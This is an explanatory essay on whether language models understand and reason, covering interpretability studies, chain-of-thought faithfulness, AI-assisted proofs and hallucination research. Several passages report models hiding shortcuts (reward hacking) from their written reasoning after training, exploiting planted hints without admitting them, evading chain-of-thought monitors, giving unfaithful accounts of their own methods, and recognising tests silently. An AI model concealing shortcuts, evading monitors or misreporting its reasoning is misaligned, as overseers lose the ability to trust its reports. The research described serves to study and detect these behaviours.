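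When asked how it had added two numbers to get 95, Claude said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign that it had used that procedure. They explain that Claude learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process. A model's description of its method is therefore weak evidence about that method, though this may not apply to reasoning that the model writes before it answers.

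The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in texts that weren't arithmetic exercises. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the feature helped Claude predict the year 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, Claude predicted 1998. Another was a table of astronomical observations, where a period of about 39 minutes had started at minute 6 and would end at minute 45.

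This makes it hard to call the feature a mere heuristic. It depends only on the last digits, but what it captures is true of every sum with those last digits, and Claude uses it even when nobody has asked for an addition. The smaller models that tied facts to particular forms of request were much less flexible.

### A board recovered from a list of moves

Some researchers look for a world model, an internal representation of the situation that a text describes. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A move in Othello can flip several of the opponent's discs, so the list doesn't directly show which colour is on each square. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but Beckmann and Queloz report that the network reliably produced legal moves, even in a quarter of the game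 tree that Li's team had excluded from training.

Li and colleagues used probes to look for the board inside the network. A probe is a classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a square is empty, black or white, from a network's internal numbers. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Linear probes for black and white did badly. More complicated probes had error rates as low as 1.7%, but they left some doubt about whether the network itself represented the board in a usable form.

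Neel Nanda and others then found that linear probes worked almost perfectly when trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The network represents the board relative to the player whose turn it is, so the same pattern stands for black on one turn and white on the next.

Finding information with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it, a limitation that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's unsolved problems. To test whether the network used its internal board, both Othello teams also altered that board, for example by changing a disc from black to white. The network then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. Changing one premise therefore changed the set of moves the network produced, which is closer to understanding, as defined earlier, than a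 change in one answer about Texas.

But Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its internal board in the last moves of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few squares are left. Nikankin and colleagues also cite a 2024 analysis which concluded that the network works by many heuristics. That conclusion is compatible with the earlier results, because a network could use many narrow rules to work out the board and then use the board to choose a move.

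### Good predictions without the right map or law

Accurate predictions don't guarantee a world model. Keyon Vafa, who also worked on the potemkin study, and different colleagues trained networks on directions for Manhattan taxi journeys. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) reports that the networks almost always gave legal turns and were very good at finding routes between two points.

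Vafa and colleagues then compared journeys that ended at the same junction. The same onward routes are possible however the taxi got there, so a network with a correct map should treat these journeys alike, but the networks often didn't. The map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' routes contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have to pass over other streets. Networks trained on efficient routes also failed on many journeys when forced to take detours.

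In the other study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force acting on a planet. A network that had learned Newton's law of gravitation could have done this easily, because the law gives the force from the masses of two bodies and the distance between them. But this network's predicted forces were badly wrong. The formulas that best fitted them looked nothing like Newton's, and they differed between samples of solar systems.

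The test is demanding because the original training did not include forces. Kepler also described the planets' orbits well without knowing the law behind them. The result shows that the network had not organised its orbit predictions around a principle it could apply to a new question about the same planets, though the predictions themselves remain accurate.

### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz propose to judge understanding by what researchers find inside a model. They distinguish three kinds, each building on the one before. Conceptual understanding requires a feature that brings together different descriptions of the same thing. State-of-the-world understanding requires the model to represent facts as connections between features and, in its more advanced form, to update those connections as the situation changes. Principled understanding requires a compact mechanism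 that unifies many facts, so the model doesn't have to memorise each one separately.

Beckmann and Queloz's main example of a concept is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the model uses the feature to produce its answers. But the feature may not have the same effect at normal levels. Replacing Texas with California is better evidence because it led to the specific answer that the explanation predicted.

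Facts are a harder case for the proposal. Beckmann and Queloz describe a fact as a learned connection that activates "in San Francisco" when the bridge feature is active. A model with this one-way connection could still show the reversal curse, so the connection is at most part of understanding the fact.

The proposal works much better for situations that change. Under it, Othello-GPT gets credit for its internal board and the taxi networks would not get the same credit, although both kinds of network nearly always predict legal moves. However, the taxi networks' inconsistent routes exposed their bad map, and Vafa and colleagues could find those routes without looking inside the networks.

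Inspecting a model's internals can mislead. One version of Othello-GPT was trained on expert games and another on random ones. In the expert version, squares far from a move influenced it, and Beckmann and Queloz suggest that the network had grasped how the parts of the board depend on each other. But when Vafa and colleagues tested Othello networks for consistency, the one trained on random games did well and the one trained on real games did badly. The influence of distant squares may reflect the habits of expert players more than a better understanding of the board.

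Modular addition is the clearest case of a compact mechanism that replaces memorised facts. But a network that adds perfectly modulo 113 can do nothing else, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, with its less elegant mixture of methods, can use addition to date a journal article. A model can therefore have a principled understanding of one narrow task without understanding more overall than a model that lacks it. Beckmann and Queloz partly anticipate this by recommending that we ask which mechanisms a model uses for a particular task instead of ranking whole models. They also expect models to keep using heuristics alongside the better mechanisms, as happens in the Dallas example.

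### Larger models and the limits of the method

The evidence is patchy even for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which came out in October 2024. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are the successes. Even in those, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Anthropic said at the time that people needed a few hours to understand what the method showed for a prompt of only tens of words. So the Dallas result shows that Claude can work through an intermediate step, but not how often it does.

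Newer tools work on larger models, but they mostly show what a model represents, not how it computes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved way to read out the concepts in a model's middle layers. In their preliminary tests, it was more reliable than earlier versions at finding the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning, such as Texas in the Claude example.

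Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model learns to describe the activity in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activity from that description. In Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases where the internal activity represented the situation as a test but the model's output didn't mention it. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true, the team checked its main findings by other methods.

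New evidence also suggests that individual neurons are easier to understand than most researchers thought. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most neurons can be understood directly, even in models with trillions of parameters. The usual view was that a neuron mixes many unrelated concepts. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main job when each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, welcomes the work but thinks some of the reaction was overexcited, and notes that the 90% comes from preliminary checks.

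Even if the estimate is right, it provides little evidence about whether models understand. The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 were easy to interpret, but they implemented a bag of heuristics. To find out whether a model understands something, researchers need to know how its neurons work together.

Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain everything a model does. Google DeepMind's team announced the change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that Anthropic's team now puts more of its effort into safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is going better, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.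 Lindsey adds that such tools are becoming more important because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

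## Do written reasoning and new proofs show that models reason?

A model's chain of thought is much easier to study than its internal activity, because anyone can read it. It often reads like a person working through a problem, with plans, checks and the occasional "aha". Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the computation that leads to the answer. Claude's account of how it adds was not faithful, but Claude gave it after answering. Text that a model writes before answering could be different, because the model takes that text as input when it produces the answer.

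New mathematical proofs are another kind of evidence, because a model cannot have memorised a proof that nobody had written. In 2026, language models helped to settle problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### Does each step affect the answer?

*Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests individual reasoning steps by altering them. Suppose a model is calculating the price of 12 tickets at £15 each and writes "12 × 15 = 180". The researchers change a number to make the step "12 × 15 = 183", then stop the reasoning there and make the model answer at once. If the model relies on the step, this should change its probability of giving its original answer.

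They did this twice for each step. Leaving the earlier steps intact shows whether the model needs this one. Altering the earlier steps as well shows whether this step can lead to the answer without their support. If *N* and *S* are the changes in probability in these two tests, the step's score is

½(|*N*| + |*S*|).

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it shifts the probability by at most half a percentage point, averaged over the two tests. On a standard set of maths problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. All eleven models in the study were open, and the largest had 1.1 trillion parameters.

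When the researchers put errors into the earlier steps, models sometimes wrote the right result in a later check but still gave the wrong answer. Adjusting the hidden state during the check corrected the answer in up to 51% of these cases, so the models could often have used the check but didn't.

Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps hardly reduced Nemotron's accuracy, whereas deleting the highest-scoring steps reduced it quickly. But the researchers deleted the steps from a finished text, so the test doesn't show whether the model needed them to write the later steps. A person who has found a good method after two bad ones can cross out the failed attempts, but might not have found the good method without them. The scores also don't measure how a step would have affected what the model wrote next, because the model must answer straight after the altered step.

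There is much less evidence about the leading closed models. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) asked four models to answer 100 school maths problems with and without written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same answer both ways 73% of the time, and GPT-5.2 46%. Those figures are hard to trust because both models got only 78% of these easy problems right, and because Claude's figure fell to 11% when Mehta collected five chains of thought per problem instead of one, although this should not have changed the individual chains.

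### Mazes solved with another maze's notes

Natural language is hard to mark as right or wrong step by step, so Kambhampati's group used mazes. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small networks from scratch to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid. Before the path, each network wrote out a search in the style of A\*, a standard algorithm. A\* repeatedly explores the square *n* with the lowest value of

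*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*),

where *g* is the number of moves from the start and *h* is an estimate of the number left. The written trace lists the squares A\* considers, with both numbers for each, and a program can check every line.

A network trained only on mazes and paths solved 10.0% of new mazes. Training with correct traces raised this to 79.9%. Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the training data so that each maze came with another maze's trace. The network trained on these irrelevant traces solved 83.3%, although none of the traces it wrote was valid for the maze it was solving. It also solved 11.7% of cave-like mazes unlike any in its training data, while the network trained on correct traces solved none of them.

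Training on correct traces didn't guarantee correct traces later, either. One network, trained on a different kind of maze, at first solved 56.2% of mazes, and 81.1% of those solutions came with a valid trace. After further training that rewarded it only for correct paths, it solved 89.1% of mazes, but only 43.4% of those solutions came with a valid trace.

The traces may have helped so much because extra tokens let a network do more computation, whatever the tokens are. Valmeekam and colleagues also found that accuracy fell when they shuffled only some of the traces, then recovered as the shuffled share approached 100%. They suggest that a consistent format matters more than correct content.

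The researchers changed the traces that the networks learned from. Quanta Magazine describes this as replacing a model's correct traces with irrelevant ones, which could wrongly suggest that they took a network trained on correct traces and swapped its traces halfway through a maze. The experiment shows that a network can benefit from meaningless text, but not that a model trained on meaningful text ignores the meaning. These networks had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, although the group reports broadly similar results with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned ordinary language.

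### Dots, numbers and borrowed reasoning

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman of New York University replaced the chain of thought with a row of dots. They showed that small networks could use the dots to solve artificial problems that they couldn't solve when answering at once. The dots have no meaning, but each one gives the network another position at which to compute. "There's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense," Merrill told Quanta Magazine. The networks needed specially designed training to use the dots, so the result shows that this is possible, not that commercial models normally do it.

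Ordinary chains of thought also store results. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that deleting everything except numbers and symbols from the reasoning had little effect on how well models solved problems such as long multiplication. *State over Tokens* (2025) suggests treating all such text as storage. A model computes each token in a separate cycle, and the tokens carry the state of the calculation from one cycle to the next. A written "180" can therefore help a later step even if the English around it is nonsense.

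But the content of the text can matter a great deal. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, removed any statement of the answer from one model's chain of thought and gave the rest to other models. On 100 medical calculations, agreement among five open models rose from 25% to 66%, though they sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. GPT-OSS-20B was right 45% of the time with no written reasoning but only 24% of the time when given the reasoning of a much weaker model, a drop that a row of dots would be unlikely to cause.

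GPT-OSS-20B scored 43% with its own reasoning, slightly worse than with none. Written reasoning can therefore change a model's answers without improving them, so it is not a reliable sign of understanding.

### Shortcuts that disappear from the text

Training can also make reasoning less faithful. In October 2026, Google published Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* and a long safety report on the same model. Google had found a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning the reward without doing the task properly) had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

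Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the signs roughly track the number of shortcuts, the model was taking about four times as many unmentioned ones by the end. In a similar run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty had mostly trained the model to stop mentioning them.

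Training can make a chain of thought unfaithful even without such an accident. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues planted hints such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" and rewarded models for following them to wrong answers. After this training, 88% of responses exploited a hint without admitting it, compared with 6% for a model that had first been trained to say when a hint influenced it. That model was also rewarded for following the hints, but it usually admitted doing so.

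Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning encourages faithful reasoning. Google still considers chain of thought worth reading, and Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* says the field has moved from dismissing it as unfaithful to mostly treating it as a useful tool to preserve. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Argon can often evade monitors that read its reasoning, but does worse on hard tasks when it evades them. This suggests that the model needs to write down at least some of its actual reasoning to do well on hard tasks.

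### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati's hypothesis would explain why meaningless text can help. He thinks a reasoning model searches its training data for something that resembles an answer, which he considers between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. In his view, the chain of thought adds text to the prompt that makes a good match more likely. He compares it to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the exact words hardly matter as long as they help you remember.

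If he is right, models should do best where they have seen many worked examples with checkable answers. Their rapid progress in maths and programming fits that prediction, but it also fits the rival view that models learn to reason in those subjects because they get reliable feedback there. More distinctively, his view predicts that models should fail on problems that need more steps than their training covered, even when they know the method. Kambhampati thinks the models in "The Illusion of Thinking" failed in this way.

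The maze results fit his view poorly. The network trained on irrelevant traces had no human reasoning to draw on, yet it found valid paths through 83.3% of test mazes it had never seen. It did this internally, while writing notes that were useless to a reader. So a meaningless chain of thought shows only that the text isn't a record of any reasoning, not whether the model reasoned.

Bubeck takes the opposite view from Kambhampati. When Quanta Magazine asked whether OpenAI's model had relied on outside software for its May 2026 proof, he replied that "the model is reasoning like a human would" and told the reporter to look at the chain of thought. OpenAI had released a rewritten summary, which two human experts produced with the help of another OpenAI model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep their models' raw chains of thought private. Nobody outside the companies can alter a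 step and see how the result changes, so the published summary can't show that the original chain of thought produced the proof in the way Bubeck suggests.

### Three results from 2026

Claims that a model has produced new mathematics need some care, because the model may have retrieved a known solution. In 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *AI and Math State of the Art*, GPT-5 had found published solutions that the keeper of a problem database had missed, and Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, conceded this. The results of 2026 are not retrieval of this kind.

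The first concerns points on a flat surface. Nine points in a row, each one unit from the next, give 8 pairs one unit apart, while the same points in a 3 × 3 grid give 12. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that as the number of points grows large, the number of such pairs can grow only slightly faster. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model found a counterexample in May. It was a general-purpose reasoning model, and according to Quanta Magazine, it solved the problem in one shot.

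The second result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to model how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians had tried for decades to establish whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out calm to reach infinite speed without any outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that OpenAI solved this problem in September. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution. They had help from AI, and their 79-page paper shows that the fluid can reach infinite speed, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*.

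The third result, announced the same day, is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge produced with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which governs how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. According to Understanding AI, the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can check every logical step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers.

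Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. Alpöge said that he was not yet expert in those steps and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". The mathematician Steven Strogatz, in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compares the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

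### Could retrieval have produced the proofs?

A model could not have recalled any of these proofs in full. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician, had been circulating a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge's announcement, but Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, says the draft takes a completely different approach.

Under Kambhampati's hypothesis, though, a model could also produce a proof by retrieving many familiar pieces and combining them. One expert's assessment of an earlier result fits this quite well. In October, an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that mathematicians regard as a stepping stone. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the proof uses many things "that people had toyed with" but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental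 capacity to combine. His first impression of the later Riemann proof was that it is completely different.

Mathematicians also do much of their work by combining known ideas. Terence Tao said in March that people value the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. A new connection between old ideas would count as a major discovery if a person made it. If it counts as retrieval when a model makes it, the retrieval hypothesis rules out little. No one yet knows whether Claude's proof contains such a connection, because the proof is too long and rough to tell.

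The unit distance result is evidence against a cruder kind of retrieval. Erdős's conjecture had stood since 1946, so a model that only repeated the literature would have had no counterexample to repeat. The point is modest, because someone can tell a model to look for a counterexample whatever mathematicians believe, but the model still had to find one.

### Could search have produced them?

A system can also find something new by trying many possibilities and checking each. In the 1990s a computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess largely by brute-force search, which few people would call understanding. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches in a similar way, with a language model proposing the candidates. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solutions to 23 of 67 problems and matched them on another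 36. One of the mathematicians involved thought an expert could have obtained any one of these results in a few months.

Checking each step can make a search much shorter. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, with ten options at each, only one of which works. There are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, far too many to try. But if a checker could identify the right option at each step, 1,000 tries would be enough.

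Lean rejects steps that don't follow, but it accepts valid steps that lead nowhere, and there are endlessly many of those in any proof. It would accept 17 million lines showing that various large numbers are even. Something else has to choose steps that lead towards the theorem. For the Riemann proof, Alpöge supplied part of that guidance and Claude supplied the rest. For the unit distance result, the model had no outside checker, if Bubeck's account is right.

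So checking explains why we can trust the Riemann proof much better than it explains how anyone found it. The guidance might still consist of heuristics in the everyday sense, like a mathematician's hunches. But a heuristic, as defined here, ignores what makes an answer right, and it is hard to see how such a rule could keep choosing useful steps through a long, new proof. Luck is not a serious alternative either, because OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October, though it would help to know how many problems the models tried and failed to solve.

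The proofs are therefore good evidence of one part of understanding, drawing the conclusions that facts support in a new context, but they are evidence only about mathematics. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in maths and still struggle to plan a wedding, which the car wash question makes plausible.

They also leave out the other part of understanding, revising conclusions when a premise changes. Researchers could test this on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by replacing the zeta function with a function that Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described in 1936. It shares an important symmetry with the zeta function but has zeros that would violate the hypothesis, so some step of a valid proof must fail after the replacement. A mathematician who understood the proof could say which step fails and why. Researchers could ask Claude the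 same question and use Lean to check whether the steps before that point still hold.

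## Does confident guessing mean that understanding is missing?

A language model that lacks a fact often makes up a plausible one, an error researchers call a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

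Some people take confident guessing as a sign that understanding is missing. They argue that someone who understood a subject would notice where their knowledge ran out, and that a system that guesses anyway is only producing likely words. In their view, even its correct answers show only functional intelligence. In SciTechDaily, Mesut Cicek, a marketing researcher who has tested ChatGPT, says that today's AI tools "just memorize" and "don't understand what they're talking about".

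The argument depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that when a model guesses, nothing inside it indicates that it is guessing. The second is that noticing one's own ignorance is part of understanding a subject.

### Why training produces guesses

Kalai and colleagues begin with facts that follow no pattern. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help anyone work out the next person's. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only ones to give that person's birthday. Alan Turing found that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. So about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays the training text never gave. A model that has learned to write birthday statements as often as people do will write some about those people, and it can only guess the dates.

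Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified setting with random facts and no errors in the training text. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate is at least

*s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers, and *N* is the number of training examples. δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in real text, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small. For birthdays, *E* is 364. With 100 million examples and *s* at 20%, the formula gives an error rate of at least 18%, minus δ. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, had a similar result but did not allow for prompts or for answers such as "I don't know".

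A model can avoid the bound by abstaining, which makes δ large. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to every other question. So their theorem explains why a newly pretrained model guesses, but not why a finished chatbot still does.

It also concerns facts that understanding can't supply. But when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one. Anyone who can spell the word can count its Ds, so a confident error here is better evidence that something is missing than an invented birthday is.

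### Why scoring rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine work this way. On those nine, a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know," and developers have good reason to prefer the higher score.

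Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right, and a correct answer scores 1 point. If wrong answers and abstentions both score 0, answering scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 points on average, so the model should answer. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, answering averages 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. Under that penalty, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. Without a penalty, even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday scores slightly more on average than abstaining.

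Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. The expected score for answering with a probability *p* of being right is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. (Their paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.)

Students respond to the same incentive. They guess on multiple-choice questions and bluff in written exams, and nobody concludes that they understand nothing about the subject. Some exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted marks for wrong answers to discourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues suggest that people learn the value of admitting doubt outside school, while models are always in the position of a student taking a test.

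Incentives can explain how DeepSeek-V3 learned to guess, but it still guessed Kalai's birthday after being told to answer only if it knew. A student who had read that instruction would have left the question blank, so the comparison with students doesn't fully excuse the model.

How often models guess varies widely, even among models of similar ability. In May 2026, the website Live in the Future listed results from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The test's hallucination rate is the share of questions that a model answered wrongly instead of abstaining, out of those it didn't answer correctly. The rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, though all three scored between 57 and 60 on a general index of ability. GPT-5.5 got 57% of all the questions right, so it must have answered about 37% wrongly and abstained on about 6%. Newer models have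 since replaced all three, but the spread in hallucination rates suggests that guessing depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, not only on what the model can do.

### Ignorance that leaves a trace

A model can give a wrong answer in at least three ways. It may lack the fact and have some internal sign of this, lack the fact without any such sign, or have the fact and still answer incorrectly.

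Models often have an internal sign of uncertainty. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are correct. In OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but much less so after reinforcement learning.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a similar change in four families of small open models after preference training, which teaches a model to produce the kind of answer that raters prefer. On multiple-choice questions, the training increased the models' overconfidence by 9.3 percentage points on average but hardly changed their accuracy. Rescaling each model's probabilities with a single number removed almost all of the extra miscalibration, and the models' confidence still separated right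 answers from wrong ones about as well as it had before preference training.

Developers can also use that information. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) reports on six open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Training them to abstain when their own token probabilities were low worked about as well as training them with labels that showed which answers were correct.

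Another way to detect a guess is to ask the question several times and see how much the answers differ in meaning. Researchers call this measure semantic entropy. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one meaning, while two different birthdays count as two. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, calculate it approximately as

−(1/*C*) × (log *p*₁ + … + log *p*_C),

where *C* is the number of different meanings and each *p* is the probability of one of them. If every answer means Paris, there is one meaning with a probability of 1, and the entropy is 0. If DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays were equally likely, the entropy would be log 3, or about 1.1. Each date looks confident by itself, but the spread gives the guess away.

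### Ignorance that leaves no trace

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes every time. If a myth is common in the training text, the model may give it a high probability and repeat it whenever someone asks. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this point with TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and notes that a wrong answer need not be a random guess. A person who learned the same myth at school would be just as sure of it.

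Models can also be overconfident about facts they seem likely to know. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability that each answer was right. It scored them by the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a model does best on average by stating its true chance of being right. Guessing randomly among four options with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875.

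Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. One volunteer is a weak baseline, but the best models can evidently report their own uncertainty when a test requires it.

Even Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident on questions that were impossible to answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. But it was severely overconfident when asked for specific words from well-known books, such as the fifth word of a certain chapter of a Harry Potter novel. One explanation is that Flash-Lite had learned which questions sound unanswerable. Such a heuristic would fail whenever an ordinary-sounding question asked for something the model had never stored.

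### Errors on facts the model has

Simhi and colleagues looked for errors that don't come from ignorance. They asked three small open models each question six times and counted a fact as known if all six answers were right. When they then put a short, irrelevant introduction before the question, the models got 4% to 14% of the known facts wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

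To check whether the models had these facts, the team adjusted the models' hidden states in a direction associated with correct answers. On one set of trivia questions, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on facts the models had never given correctly. Most errors remained, but the difference supports the distinction between lacking a fact and failing to use it.

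Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts came with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. "High" is relative here, meaning above the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones. In a related study, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), that cut-off was a probability of only 0.5 for one model. But training to follow instructions made the problem worse. The most certain 20% or so of errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the original Mistral model and at least 0.9 in its instruction-trained version.

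The confident errors recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* compared two introductions, one in the voice of a child with a school project and another about two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a test. Of all the confident errors that Llama made after either introduction, 27% occurred after both, compared with about 4% for random sets of its errors of the same size. The Alice and Bob version is a poor test of what a model knows, since it casts the model as the weaker student and says that guessing is better than not answering. However, in *HACK*, plain instructions to be accurate produced nearly as many errors on known facts.

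As in Jang and colleagues' tests with capital cities, the model has the fact, but irrelevant wording changes its answer. Rewarding models for answering "I don't know" would do little to fix this, because the model does have the fact and, in the confident cases, there is no low probability to signal an error.

### Confidence that doesn't guide the decision

A model may also have a usable sign of doubt and not act on it. To test this, Moon gave 500 short factual questions to 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and added the kind of scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. With a confidence threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%.

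The models were not following the rule, even though that looks like caution. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made them abstain more, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it. On 40% of the questions, one model declined to answer at some threshold but answered at a stricter one. No fixed estimate of its chance of being right could justify both decisions, although the stated threshold might have changed its estimate.

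Moon then told the models how likely their answer was to be correct, so that they only had to compare that number with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.037. A simple program that used the models' own confidence did better. It asked each model how likely its answer was to be right, corrected that figure using known answers, and gave the answer only if the result exceeded the threshold. It answered 46% of the questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But the correction didn't always carry over to other questions. When Moon fitted it to one dataset and used it on a harder one, the program did worse at the 75% threshold than never answering.

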